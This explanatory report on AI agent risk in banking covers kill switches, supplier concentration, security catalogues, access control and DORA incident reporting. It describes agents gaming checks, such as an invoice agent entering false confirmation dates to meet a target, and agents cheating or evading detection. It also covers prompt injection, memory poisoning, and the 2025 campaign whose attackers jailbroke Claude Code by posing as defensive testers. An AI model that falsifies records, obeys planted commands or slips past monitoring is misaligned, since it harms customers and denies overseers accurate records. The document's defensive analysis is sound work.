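### What a sudden halt could disrupt

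A kill switch limits how long harmful actions continue, but it also stops the useful ones. If the bank halted all 200 invoice agents, 6,000 actions an hour would stop, and suppliers might go unpaid. Doing the work by hand would take 200 people at two minutes an action. The bank may no longer employ that many, or they may have forgotten how to do the work. DIGIT lists the deskilling of staff among the risks in the FSB's final report.

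A halt can also leave work half done. An agent might have changed a supplier's account number but not yet asked the customer to confirm it. Another might have queued a payment that will still go out after the agent has stopped. Staff would have to find out what each copy had finished before they restarted anything, or the agents might pay the same invoices twice. An attacker who knew about the switch might try to trigger it, since a false alarm could stop the bank's payments without any theft.

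The FSB therefore counts gradual restrictions as a form of kill switch, with people taking over the agents' work in stages. The invoice agents, for example, could lose the ability to pay new accounts but keep sorting mail. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* sets the aim of "trusted recovery", meaning that when a bank resumes, it should have its systems running and be confident in its data and transaction records. That takes longer than switching the agents back on, so a bank needs to practise it before an incident.

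### Many banks, few suppliers

A bank can limit its own agents, but it has little control over how many other banks depend on the same suppliers. The FSB describes high concentration among providers of cloud computing, hardware and foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run). Some companies provide more than one of these. Important parts of the supply chain may also be in one region, where a natural disaster could affect all of them.

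Buying from different vendors may not spread the risk. Bryan Zhang, whose Cambridge initiative worked on the Dubai paper, writes in the paper's foreword that diverse direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. Ten banks might buy invoice agents from ten software companies, seven of which use the same model. Each bank would see a different name on its contract, and nobody would see all ten contracts unless a supervisor collected them.

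A shared model could become unavailable and stop the work at seven banks at once, or it could keep running and make the same mistake at all seven. The FSB is particularly concerned about the second possibility in markets, where firms using similar models might all sell at the same time and worsen a fall in prices. This remains mostly a future risk because generative AI still rarely trades on its own.

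The FSB advises firms that use outside AI for high-risk work to plan for losing that AI, by lining up another supplier or keeping the ability to do the work by hand. A second supplier is only a partial answer, because models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks and how often they cheat, so the bank would have to test the replacement just as thoroughly. And if all seven banks had chosen the same replacement, its supplier might not have enough capacity for them.

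Zhang makes the related point that defensive measures protecting one institution can amplify disruption when many take them together. A bank that disconnects a hacked supplier protects its own customers, but if twenty banks do so on the same afternoon, businesses that depend on that supplier may be unable to make or receive payments.

Concentration has benefits too. A large supplier can afford a better security team than most banks, and it can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Splitting work among many small suppliers would lose some of these benefits. There is a stronger case for ensuring that someone outside the bank can see how much banks depend on a supplier and can test that supplier.

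In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which gives regulators direct oversight of the services it provides to financial firms. In April 2026, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, complained that these powers were "sitting unused". A Treasury minister, Lucy Rigby, expected the first decisions that year but would not name the firms under consideration, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It was therefore unclear whether they included any AI developer.

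### Agents that deal with other agents

Agents at different firms can also cause harm by reacting to one another. Suppose the invoice agent resends any payment that another bank returns, and that bank's fraud agent treats repeated payments as suspicious and returns them. Both agents follow their instructions, but the supplier goes unpaid and may have its account frozen. A rule that allows only one retry would prevent this.

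Collusion, which the FSB also lists as a risk, is different because the agents would be working together towards a shared goal. The closest experimental evidence is the spread of cheating between agents in Vaid's study, but those agents were imitating each other and showed no sign of an agreement. Agents that run on the same model can also act alike without any contact, in which case an investigator who looked only for messages between them would find nothing.

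The FSB recommends testing how agents interact before and after deployment, and restricting their contact with other agents until the firm is confident that the contact is safe. A bank can do this for its own agents but can't easily test them against another bank's, which may change overnight, so it will have to rely heavily on capping retries, message volumes and total payments. For now, unplanned loops seem a more likely problem than collusion, because two ordinary rules are enough to cause a loop if each keeps triggering the other.

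### What the 2026 warnings were about

Supervisors issued several warnings about AI and financial stability in the summer of 2026. Most were about AI used by attackers. The clearest exception came in June, when Breeden discussed what firms' own agents might do and signalled that these agents might need their own rules.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, found that rapid advances in AI, and unequal access to it, had increased cyber and operational risks. teiss reports that the Bank was unsure whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more, but expected that firms would need to update their software more often. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, took the report to mean that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of an existing risk.

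The same day, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, published a formal warning about cyber attacks using frontier AI. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), the warning describes models that can find vulnerabilities, write working attacks and carry them out autonomously. The board expects these models to help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term, but to strengthen defences eventually.

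The board's concern about suppliers applies to a bank's own invoice agents, even though the "severe" rating was not about them. The board warned that the EU's reliance on AI companies based elsewhere creates "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks", according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). If a foreign government made a developer withdraw a model, every European bank with an agent running on it would lose that agent, however well the bank had secured it.

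In his August letter, Andrew Bailey warned of cyber risk, asked governments to support the safe release of frontier models, and asked firms to make sure that critical technology suppliers could withstand disruption (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026). Resilient suppliers are useful to a bank whatever causes the disruption.

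### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an attack in which the attackers used AI agents of their own rather than a bank's. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. They got into a few of the targets.

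Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In the FSB's terms, the attackers were humans in command. They could accept this arrangement more easily than a bank can, because they lost little when an attempt failed. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, and the attackers still succeeded in some cases. A bank whose agents made up account numbers would have to compensate its customers.

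None of the oversight that a bank applies to its own agents would have stopped this, because the bank had no payment to approve and no agent to sample or shut off. Anthropic could cut off access, and it banned the accounts involved. A supplier that serves many customers can sometimes detect a campaign that looks to each victim like a few odd requests. The targets had to rely on ordinary defences such as installing software updates quickly, strong logins and separation between networks.

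The bank's limits on its own agents would start to matter if intruders like these got inside and found the invoice agent's credentials, because the intruders could then send payment requests as fast as the payment system accepted them. A cap on total payments and a hold on new accounts would still restrict what they could take, provided the payment system enforced both and the intruders could not use the agent's credentials to change them.

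## How the risk fits cybersecurity frameworks

In its June draft, the FSB advises firms to adapt their existing security practices, and argues that these can be effective even against advanced AI models. That seems right for most controls. For example, banks capped total payments long before they had AI agents. The catalogues that security teams use to search for threats fit agents less well, because they mainly describe what attackers do, and an agent can cause the same damage without an attacker.

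### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm by which of three aims it undermines. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see information. Integrity means data and systems stay correct and nobody changes them without permission. Availability means systems work when people need them.

A leak of customer records is a failure of confidentiality, whether a hidden command or a helpful reply caused it. Harmful commands mostly damage integrity. If the invoice agent overwrites a supplier's account number, the bank's records are wrong, and so is every payment that relies on them. An outage at the model's provider and an endless exchange of messages that clogs the shared mailbox are both failures of availability.

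According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a hidden instruction that triggers an agent's tools could violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. A single email carrying such an instruction can therefore threaten all three. Defending one aim can also mean giving up another. Halting the agents protects records and money but reduces availability, so the bank should decide before an incident how long a halt it would accept.

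None of the three definitions requires an attacker, so they are a good starting point for agents. Integrity is the difficult one, because on a narrow reading it fails only when someone without permission changes something, and the invoice agent has permission to fill in the "customer confirmed" field. A security team using this reading could see a false confirmation date and conclude that integrity had not failed. MITRE takes a broader view in its description of how attacks end, and notes that a business process can look fine after an attacker has altered it. A bank needs this broader view for mistakes as well as attacks.

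### What the three catalogues list

The FSB's draft points firms to three specialist sources on AI security risks. They come from OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists; MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government; and NIST, the American standards agency.

OWASP is best known for its lists of the ten most serious risks in particular types of software. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced a list for AI agents in December 2025. Four of its entries are ways for an attacker to get in:

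- **Agent goal hijack:** hidden text changes what the agent is trying to do.
- **Memory and context poisoning:** planted material influences the agent later.
- **Supply chain vulnerabilities:** the weakness is in a tool or component from another company.
- **Insecure inter-agent communication:** an attacker forges or intercepts messages between agents, such as a false report that the customer has confirmed.

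Three more risks concern the agent's powers. Tool misuse means using a legitimate tool harmfully, and identity and privilege abuse means using credentials beyond their intended scope. The software company Auth0 summarises unexpected code execution as the agent running a command that lets an attacker take over the server. The invoice agent has no code runner, but the bank should check that the platform it bought doesn't include one.

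The last three entries are cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation and rogue agents. In a cascading failure, one fault spreads through connected agents. In human-agent trust exploitation, a convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use "rogue agents" for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

They write that these risks are "not theoretical", and their announcement names an incident or exploit for six of the ten. But one of the six is EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that researchers found and reported. The announcement names no case for cascading failures or trust exploitation. The list is a sound guide to what can go wrong, but it is less useful for deciding which risk to spend money on first, because experts chose the entries and the announcement gives no figures for how often each occurs.

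ATLAS covers an attack from beginning to end. It divides attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are their goals during the attack, and techniques, which are methods of achieving those goals. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics. An attacker might start with reconnaissance, by finding out which agent platform the bank uses, and then rehearse the attack on a copy of the agent, which MITRE calls attack staging. The attacker gains initial access when the invoice reaches the mailbox, and a false note in the agent's memory gives the attacker persistence. The agent then retrieves the customer's record, which is collection, and emails it out, which is exfiltration.

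The bank will rarely see the rehearsal, because it can take place entirely on the attacker's computers. The bank has a chance to stop the attack at every later step, and setting out those steps is the main advantage of ATLAS over a list of risks. MITRE also labels each technique "feasible" if the evidence comes from research, "demonstrated" if it comes from a realistic demonstration, or "realized" if it comes from a real attack. The FSB's list of agentic risks has no comparable labels.

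ATLAS has grown quickly. Vectra AI, a security company, counted 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 a month later in *MITRE ATLAS explained*. In May, MITRE (2026) reported that one project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over 20 case studies, as part of an effort to cover agents and language models better. A bank that checked its invoice agent against ATLAS in October 2025 should therefore check it again.

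NIST's taxonomy gives agreed names and categories to attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Vectra AI lists the taxonomy's main classes of attack as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. An evasion attack makes small changes to an input so that a model misjudges it, for example by altering a forged invoice until a fraud detector accepts it. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data, and abuse attacks use a system for a purpose its owner did not intend.

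Shared names help a bank, its supplier and an examiner discuss the same weakness, but they can also mislead. "Poisoning" originally meant changing a model during training. Poisoning the invoice agent's memory doesn't change the model, so the bank can repair the damage by deleting the false note, without retraining.

### Matching supervisors' categories to the catalogues

The table shows approximate matches between the FSB's agentic risks and the three catalogues. It splits erroneous actions and data breaches by cause because the catalogues treat the causes very differently.

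| FSB risk | Security aim | OWASP | ATLAS tactics | NIST classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Mostly integrity | Tool misuse; privilege abuse; rogue agents | Privilege escalation, impact (attacks only) | Abuse (attacks only) |
| Erroneous actions: misalignment | Mostly integrity | Rogue agents | **No match** | **No match** |
| Erroneous actions: plain error | Mostly integrity | Partial: tool misuse | **No match** | **No match** |
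| Data breach: attack | Confidentiality | Goal hijack; tool misuse | Collection, exfiltration | Privacy, abuse |
| Data breach: accident | Confidentiality | Partial: tool misuse | **No match** | **No match** |
| Disruption to connected systems | Availability | Cascading failures; insecure inter-agent communication | Impact, lateral movement (attacks only) | Abuse (attacks only) |
| Inadequate human oversight | All three | Partial: trust exploitation | **No match** | **No match** |
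| Memory poisoning | Integrity first | Memory and context poisoning | Persistence | Poisoning, loosely |
| Agents that evade detection | All three | Rogue agents | Defense evasion (attacks only) | **No match** |

The last row has no match under NIST, even though "evasion" is one of NIST's classes, because NIST uses the term for a person fooling a model. The FSB is worried about an agent getting past the bank's security software.

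Apart from that row and the one on oversight, all the gaps are in rows for risks that don't involve an attacker. ATLAS includes human approval as a defence, but a failure of that approval is not an attacker's tactic.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. The FSB recommends it for agents and for any sub-agents they create. It is the most useful control in the draft's list because it works regardless of why an agent misbehaves. An agent without access to payroll data can't retrieve it from the database, whether the agent is hijacked, misaligned or confused.

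The invoice agent needs to read invoices, compare account numbers, write to customers and add payments to a queue. It doesn't need to release payments, edit account numbers or open the payroll system. If it passes attachments to a sub-agent that extracts the amounts, the sub-agent doesn't need access to the customer database.

A bank can set all this up correctly and still lose the benefit through a shared tool. If several agents query the customer database through the same connector, and the connector has its own account that can read everything, the invoice agent's narrow permissions make no difference, because the database checks only the connector's account. MITRE recommends that a shared tool take on the permissions and restrictions of whichever agent is calling it.

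Many agents probably have too much access. MITRE describes agents as attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. This is understandable, because a bank uses an agent partly to handle cases that nobody foresaw, and nobody can list in advance the access those cases will need. When the agent gets stuck, the easiest fix is to add a permission, and few people will remember to remove it later. The bank could give each extra permission an expiry date, so that someone has to request it again.

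Least privilege can't prevent misuse of access that the task really does need, such as the ability to queue payments.

### Network segments, layers and logs

Network segmentation divides a bank's systems into zones and blocks all traffic between them except on approved connections. The FSB advises firms to document which systems are connected to the internet, ask whether each connection is necessary, and put their most valuable systems in small zones of their own. The bank could place the invoice agent in a zone that connects only to the mailbox, the customer database and the payment queue. Then, even if the agent found a payroll password in a folder, it could not reach the payroll server to use it.

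Like least privilege, network segmentation works for all three causes. It would also have contained the Claude models that attacked real systems from a misconfigured test environment. But it doesn't stop harm that travels over an approved connection, such as a payment to a criminal's account, which uses the same connection as a payment to the printing firm.

Layered defence, or defence in depth, means having several controls so that the rest still work when one fails. The FSB considers it particularly important for advanced AI, which can sometimes defeat a layer such as detection. The layers need to fail for different reasons. If a filter and a payment rule each missed 10% of attacks, and the misses were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. If both missed the same attacks, 10% would get through, the same as with one layer.

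For the invoice agent, combining a warning in the instructions with a filter on incoming email is a weak defense, because both rely on a language model that reads the attacker's text. Combining either one with a hold on payments to new accounts is stronger, because no wording in the email can affect the hold.

Without logs, a bank may never learn what an agent did, though logging alone doesn't prevent harm. MITRE recommends recording an agent's intermediate steps, the data and tools it used, and its identity. The FSB would add the agent's reasoning at each decision point and its own interpretation of success. That interpretation could reveal a loophole, for example if the invoice agent treated a job as finished once the confirmation field contained a date.

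The FSB also wants firms to look for patterns of tool use that suggest an agent is straying from its task. For example, an agent that opens 40 customer records to process one invoice should trigger an alert, whether the cause is an attacker or a misunderstanding. This monitoring would not catch a false confirmation date, because the log entry would look the same if the date were true.

Logs can also leak data. A full log of the model's inputs includes every customer record the agent has read, so it needs protection at least as strong as the database's. The agent should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Otherwise, a hidden instruction to erase the evidence could succeed, like the one in the hypothetical invoice from EFR, an industry body.

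### Access that changes with context

Identity and access management (IAM) systems establish who or what is acting and what it may do. Banks built them mainly for people, whose access changes when they change jobs, but an agent's needs can change from one minute to the next. The FSB therefore recommends "dynamic" IAM for agents, which grants, changes or withdraws permissions in real time.

The FSB's examples of context are the user's behaviour, location and device security. Location and device are of little use for an agent that always runs on the same server, so its current task is a better basis for granting access. Suppose the invoice agent can read 200,000 customer records but handles 300 invoices a day. If the database let it read a record only while it was working on that customer's invoice, a hijacked agent could read at most 300 records a day, or 0.15% of the total.

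An attacker could still choose which 300, by sending invoices addressed to particular customers. The bank could prevent this by opening a record only when the invoice comes from a supplier that the customer has paid before, and sending other invoices to a clerk. Either way, the limit also helps prevent mistakes, because an agent cannot paste another customer's file into a reply if it cannot open it.

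Context can also include what the agent has just read. MITRE suggests restricting an agent's tools once untrusted material enters the model's input, and always requiring a person to confirm the most serious actions. A strict version of the tool restriction would disable the invoice agent, since every job starts with an email from outside. The bank could instead divide the work between two agents. The first would read the email and pass on only the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. The second would have the tools but never see the email. An attacker could still supply a false account number, but could not pass a command to the second agent, provided ordinary software checked that each field contained only what it should.

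### Valid credentials, wrong purpose

Access checks verify who is making a request and whether that account is allowed to make it, but normally not why. A hijacked invoice agent that uses its real key to retrieve a customer's record therefore passes every check.

Programmers have long called this the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a program to do something for him that he lacks the power to do himself.

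MITRE notes that attackers are also harder to detect when they use legitimate credentials, such as stolen passwords. But a thief with an employee's password may stand out by logging in from another country or at three in the morning, while a hijacked agent sends its requests from the usual server, during the usual job, through the usual tools. The security company Zenity, which worked with MITRE on agent techniques for ATLAS, describes how attackers can place stolen data in a normal-looking tool request, such as one to send an email, edit a document or update a customer record.

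The bank can check a request's purpose only if it attaches that purpose to the request. When an invoice arrives, ordinary software could create a job ticket that names one customer and one supplier and sets a maximum payment. The database and the payment system would then reject any request that didn't match the ticket. An agent working on the printing firm's invoice could not retrieve another customer's record or pay £48,000 instead of £4,800.

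If the software copies the account number on a ticket from an attacker's invoice, the fraudulent payment will match the ticket. The account number has to come from a source the invoice's sender can't change, such as the customer's record of past payments.

The bank can also watch for unusual behaviour. The FSB suggests tools that use context to prevent data loss, and these might flag the first time the invoice agent attaches a customer's full file to an email. They would probably miss a single false payment of an ordinary amount. Behavioural monitoring is therefore more useful against large leaks than against a fraudster who takes a few thousand pounds at a time.

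### When there is no adversary

Every tactic description in ATLAS begins with "The adversary is", so a bank that used ATLAS as its only checklist would find no entry for an agent that mistakes an automatic reply for a confirmation. NIST's four classes have the same limit because they are all kinds of attack.

OWASP's list goes further by including harm that involves no attacker, though not consistently. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, the tool misuse entry covers harm from ambiguous prompts as well as from injection. The rogue agents entry is less clear. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include misalignment in it, but Auth0's summary defines rogue agents as "compromised agents" that stray from their intended scope. A bank that relied on the summary could easily treat the whole entry as a category of attack and overlook an agent that went wrong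 without being compromised.

ATLAS's focus on attacks is useful because attackers, unlike mistakes, can study a defence and adapt to it. Many of the defences also apply to mistakes and misalignment. For example, one mitigation MITRE lists is training a model to stay within its task and support the organisation's goals, which addresses misalignment directly even though none of the tactics do.

The gap matters more after an incident. A security team usually responds by finding the intruder, replacing the stolen credentials and restoring what changed. If the invoice agent has been misreading automatic replies, there is no intruder, and the agent can repeat the mistake with new credentials. The team might close the case because it found no sign of an attack. The bank should decide in advance who takes over such cases and make sure that person can change the agent's instructions.

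A bank can fill the gap in its threat model by starting from the harm. If the harm is a customer's money going to the wrong account, the bank would list each route the money could take, then ask how an attacker, a wrong goal or a mistake could send it that way. The catalogues cover most of the attacks, but the bank has to work out the wrong goals and mistakes from its own procedures, with help from the people who used to process the invoices.

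### Identifying the bank's own agents

The FSB recommends giving agents individual identifiers and documenting them. Suppose 200 copies of the invoice agent share one account. The payment system would record 6,000 actions an hour under a single name, and if one copy paid the wrong supplier, nobody could tell which. The bank also couldn't withdraw one copy's access without stopping the other 199.

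Separate identifiers let staff halt one copy and trace everything it did. This helps most when only one copy has a problem, such as a false note in its own memory. If all 200 copies share a faulty instruction, staff can use the identifiers to confirm this quickly, but halting one copy will achieve very little.

An identifier also guarantees less about an agent than a staff number does about a person, because an agent keeps its name but may behave differently if the supplier replaces the underlying model. The bank should record the model version and the instructions alongside the identifier, so that an investigator can tell what was running on a given day. MITRE adds that firms should decommission agents they no longer need. An intruder who takes over a forgotten agent could make payments if its payments key still works.

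Delegated authority becomes an issue when an agent acts for a particular member of staff. For example, a clerk who may release payments of up to £1,000 might ask an agent to release one of £4,800. If the agent uses its own account, which has broader permissions, the payment goes through and the clerk has exceeded the limit without breaking into anything. MITRE's rule is that an agent representing a user should have no permissions the user lacks.

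Giving an agent all of its user's permissions would also be a mistake. An agent that sorts a finance director's email doesn't need the director's authority to transfer millions. An agent should have only those of its user's permissions that its task requires, and any sub-agent it delegates to should have fewer still.

### Agents that act for customers

Banks can apply these rules to agents they run, but they have much less control over their customers' agents, which may run on a customer's laptop or another company's servers.

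Some customers give an agent their password. In a speech in November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), advised the public against this because there is "insufficient assurance of safety" (Tan, 2026, *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance*). His advice placed no duty on banks.

The advice is sound for reasons beyond the quality of the agents. A login normally carries all of the customer's powers, so a customer who shares it with an agent to check a balance also enables the agent to empty the account. The bank sees only the customer's name and can't tell whether a person or a program is acting. If the agent misbehaves, the bank can stop it only by locking the customer out too.

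In the same speech, Chia said a bank doesn't know whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is keeping to its instructions. He also asked who is responsible if the agent goes beyond them, but left the question open, according to AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026). Responsibility is harder to assign here than with the bank's own invoice agent, because the customer chose the agent, a software company built it, and the bank carried out the order.

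Customers' agents could also weaken the bank's safeguards. The invoice agent's main protection against a changed account number is a message asking the customer to confirm it. If the customer's agent reads that message, finds the same fraudulent invoice in the customer's mailbox and replies "confirmed", no person has checked the number. The reply comes from the right address, so the bank would have no reason to doubt it. When an invoice gives a new account number, the bank should ask for confirmation in a way that an agent can't complete alone, such as a phone call.

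MAS plans to develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol. According to AsiaOne, it will give a financial institution information about an agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, and its origins and reliability. The institution can then decide what the agent may do and provide a separate secure channel for it. In a white paper earlier in the year, MAS and financial firms proposed that institutions check and record an agent's proposed actions before carrying them out (summarised in Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026).

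A separate channel would solve several problems with passwords. The bank could let an agent view balances without letting it make payments, and could cut off the agent's access without affecting the customer's. It could also tell an agent's confirmation from a person's, which would protect the invoice agent's check.

The protocol would not show whether an agent is still under its owner's control. Suppose a company's agent has a mandate to pay suppliers up to £5,000, and a hidden instruction makes it send £4,800 to a criminal. The agent's identity, authority and mandate would all be in order, so this is another case of valid credentials being used for the wrong purpose. The mandate would stop the payment if it also named the permitted accounts.

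Reliability will probably be the hardest item to state. The attack tests showed that a model's resistance depends heavily on the attacker and the setting, so a single rating could reassure a bank without giving it much information. A rating would also go out of date whenever the agent's developer changed the model.

MAS will also set up a sandbox, or supervised trial, with the Future of Finance Institute. In one planned use, a company's agent would monitor its cash and upcoming payments, decide when to move money, and move it using tokenised deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens). The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its own controls and terms for accepting each instruction.

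With this division, a harmful payment would have to get past limits set by both the company and the bank. The bank's limits matter most if an attacker has taken over the company's systems and can rewrite the mandate, because the bank's hold on new accounts would still apply.

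## How the risk fits operational-risk, model-risk and third-party frameworks

When a harmful payment gets past a bank's security controls, the bank has to record the loss, decide whether to report it and work out who pays. Supervisors wrote the rules for these tasks to deal with dishonest people, broken systems and inaccurate estimates. An AI agent that sends money to the wrong account can look like any of these, and some of the rules cover such cases much better than others.

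### Operational risk and its seven types of loss

The Basel Committee defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If the invoice agent pays a criminal and the bank has to refund the customer, the refund counts as an operational loss, but any business the bank loses because other customers read about it and leave does not.

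The Basel Committee's definition of operational risk easily covers AI agents, because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. Banks have more difficulty sorting losses caused by agents into the Committee's seven event types.

| Event type | What it covers | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts intended to defraud, steal or get round the law or company policy, involving an insider | A clerk plants a false note in the agent's memory so that it pays a friend |
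| External fraud | Acts by an outsider intended to defraud, steal or get round the law | A hidden command in an invoice diverts a payment |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law | The bank unlawfully dismisses a clerk for a payment the agent made |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failure to meet a duty to clients, or a badly designed product | The agent sends a customer's file to a supplier |
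| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, vandalism and similar events | A flood destroys the servers that run the agent |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of hardware, software or networks | An outage at the model's supplier stops the agent |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing of transactions, and problems with counterparties and suppliers | The agent pays an invoice twice |

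If an attacker uses a hidden command to make a bank's AI agent divert payments, the loss counts as external fraud, because the only person who intended to steal was an outsider. The same label would apply if the attacker had fooled a clerk with a forged letter, so the bank can't tell from loss figures alone whether its agents are easier to fool than its staff.

Accidental leaks are a little harder to classify. The Committee lists breaches of privacy under clients, products and business practices, which is probably where an agent that pastes a customer's file into a reply belongs. But a leak enters the loss data only if it costs the bank money, such as compensation or legal fees, so even a large leak won't appear there if nobody complains.

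The hardest case to classify is the agent that enters a false confirmation date to meet its two-day target. The best fit is execution, delivery and process management, where the Committee's examples include the misoperation of a model or system. If a clerk had deliberately got round company policy in the same way, the bank could record an internal fraud, but that category presupposes an insider with intent. An agent is not a person, and nobody can establish that it intended anything in the sense a fraud investigator needs.

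The answer changes if an employee knew about the false dates. If a manager noticed them and kept quiet because they helped the team's bonus, the case would involve both an insider and intent.

### Why the label matters

Banks use past losses to estimate future ones, so recording a loss in the wrong category distorts the estimate. For example, a payments team might make 60 keying errors in a year, at an average cost of £300. An AI agent might then make 480 wrongful payments of £4,800 each, none of which the bank recovers. Counted as one event, that is a loss of £2.3 million. If the bank records it in the same category as the keying errors, the average loss there rises from £300 to about £38,000, which is far too high for a keying error and far too low for the agent's failure.

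Who investigates also tends to depend on the label. Operations managers usually handle processing errors and respond with training or a second check, while fraud investigators look for a culprit. Neither group would naturally ask whether the two-day target and the weak date field had together encouraged the agent to cheat. With little effort, a bank can keep the Committee's seven types and add its own tag for the cause, such as an attacker, a wrong goal or a plain error.

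One thing the label won't change is how much capital the bank must hold. In the Committee's current method, the charge for operational risk is a component based on the bank's income and activity (BIC) multiplied by

ln(*e* − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8).

The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years, across all seven event types. If a bank has a business indicator component (BIC) of £300 million and average annual losses of £20 million, its LC is also £300 million and the multiplier is exactly 1. The £2.3 million event would add about £1 million to that bank's capital requirement, whichever type the bank assigned it to. In the EU and Britain it would add nothing, because both have fixed the multiplier at 1.

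The Committee lets banks leave out losses below €20,000, so small losses may not enter the calculation. A single wrongful payment of £4,800 would fall below that threshold unless the bank grouped it with others from the same cause. The first few false dates, when the fault is easiest to fix, could therefore be missing from the official loss data, so a bank should keep its own record of them.

### Keeping critical services running

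Loss data record past failures, whereas rules on operational resilience concern whether a bank could keep its critical services running through a disruption, or restore them within a set tolerance. British rules require firms to identify their important business services and set the maximum disruption they could tolerate for each. Firms must then map the people, systems and suppliers behind each service and test whether they would stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

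Suppose the bank decides that no urgent invoice may go out more than one working day late, and then tests a halt of all 200 invoice agents. If 50 trained staff can take over and each action takes them two minutes, they can do a quarter of the agents' normal work. That is enough if urgent invoices make up less than a quarter of the total and the staff can identify them. They may not be able to identify them if the agents also sorted the invoices.

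A tolerance measured only in time would miss an agent that promptly pays the wrong accounts, because the service keeps running. The British rules require a measure of time but let firms add others, so the bank could also set a limit of, say, 20 wrongful payments. With 6,000 actions an hour and 2% of them harmful, the agents could reach that limit in ten minutes.

In the 2026 scenario from Britain's Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, an attacker uses AI to create staff accounts and commit crime at scale. A bank running the exercise would assume that the false accounts already exist and ask how soon anyone would notice them. It would also have to decide whether payments could continue while it checked which staff accounts were real.

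The false accounts could also defeat the controls on the bank's own agents. A false clerk account could approve every payment the invoice agent holds for review, and a false administrator account could rewrite the agent's instructions. The bank should therefore include its approval queue in the exercise.

The test scenario also needs a second version with no attacker, in which the agents have been entering false dates for a week. The FSB encourages firms to include AI scenarios in their cyber and ICT tests, and this one would be easy to write. Restoring from a backup would not help much, because the backup would contain the false dates too. Staff would have to phone customers to rebuild the records.

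The Dubai Financial Services Authority considers existing resilience frameworks still relevant, but asks whether AI changes the speed and scale of events enough to require different assumptions. For example, it may be reasonable for a bank to allow four hours to notice a problem with a clerk who makes 30 payments an hour, but not with 200 agents.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU has put many of these ideas into binding law. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers how firms manage ICT risk, report incidents, test their systems and deal with technology suppliers.

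DORA defines an ICT incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. This includes accidents as well as attacks. For banks and payment firms, DORA also covers incidents that harm payment data or services, even if ICT was not the cause. An agent with valid credentials can therefore cause an incident under DORA without breaking into any system.

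A firm must report an incident to its supervisor if it is "major". This means that it affects a critical service and also meets one of two conditions. One is successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may lead to data losses. The other is that the incident passes at least two of several thresholds, which include:

- costs above €100,000
- more than 10% of the customers who use the service
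- a duration of more than 24 hours
- an impact in two or more EU countries
- damage to data that harms the firm's business or its ability to meet legal duties.

If the invoice agent belonged to an EU bank, the 480 wrongful payments would almost certainly be reportable, because they cost far more than €100,000 and the false dates damaged records that the bank relies on. A single wrongful payment of £4,800 would normally fall well short of being reportable, as would one customer's file sent to the wrong supplier. However, data-protection law may separately require the bank to report a leak of personal information within 72 hours.

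Under DORA, the bank would not have to decide whether the agent "intended" anything, so the incident that fits the Basel event types worst is fairly easy to handle. Malice matters only for the condition about access. A hidden command in an invoice is malicious, but the attacker never logs in, so a bank could dispute whether this is unauthorised access. Reporting it would be safer, since the attacker has in effect used the agent's credentials.

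DORA also counts small incidents together if they recur within six months, share an apparent root cause and jointly pass the thresholds. A few false dates each week could become reportable this way, but only if the bank has recorded what caused each one, which is another reason to tag losses by cause.

A bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one about a month later. American banks have 36 hours to tell their regulators about a serious breach (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). Either deadline could pass before a bank knows whether an attacker, a loophole or a misreading was responsible, so the first report should describe the harm and leave the cause open.

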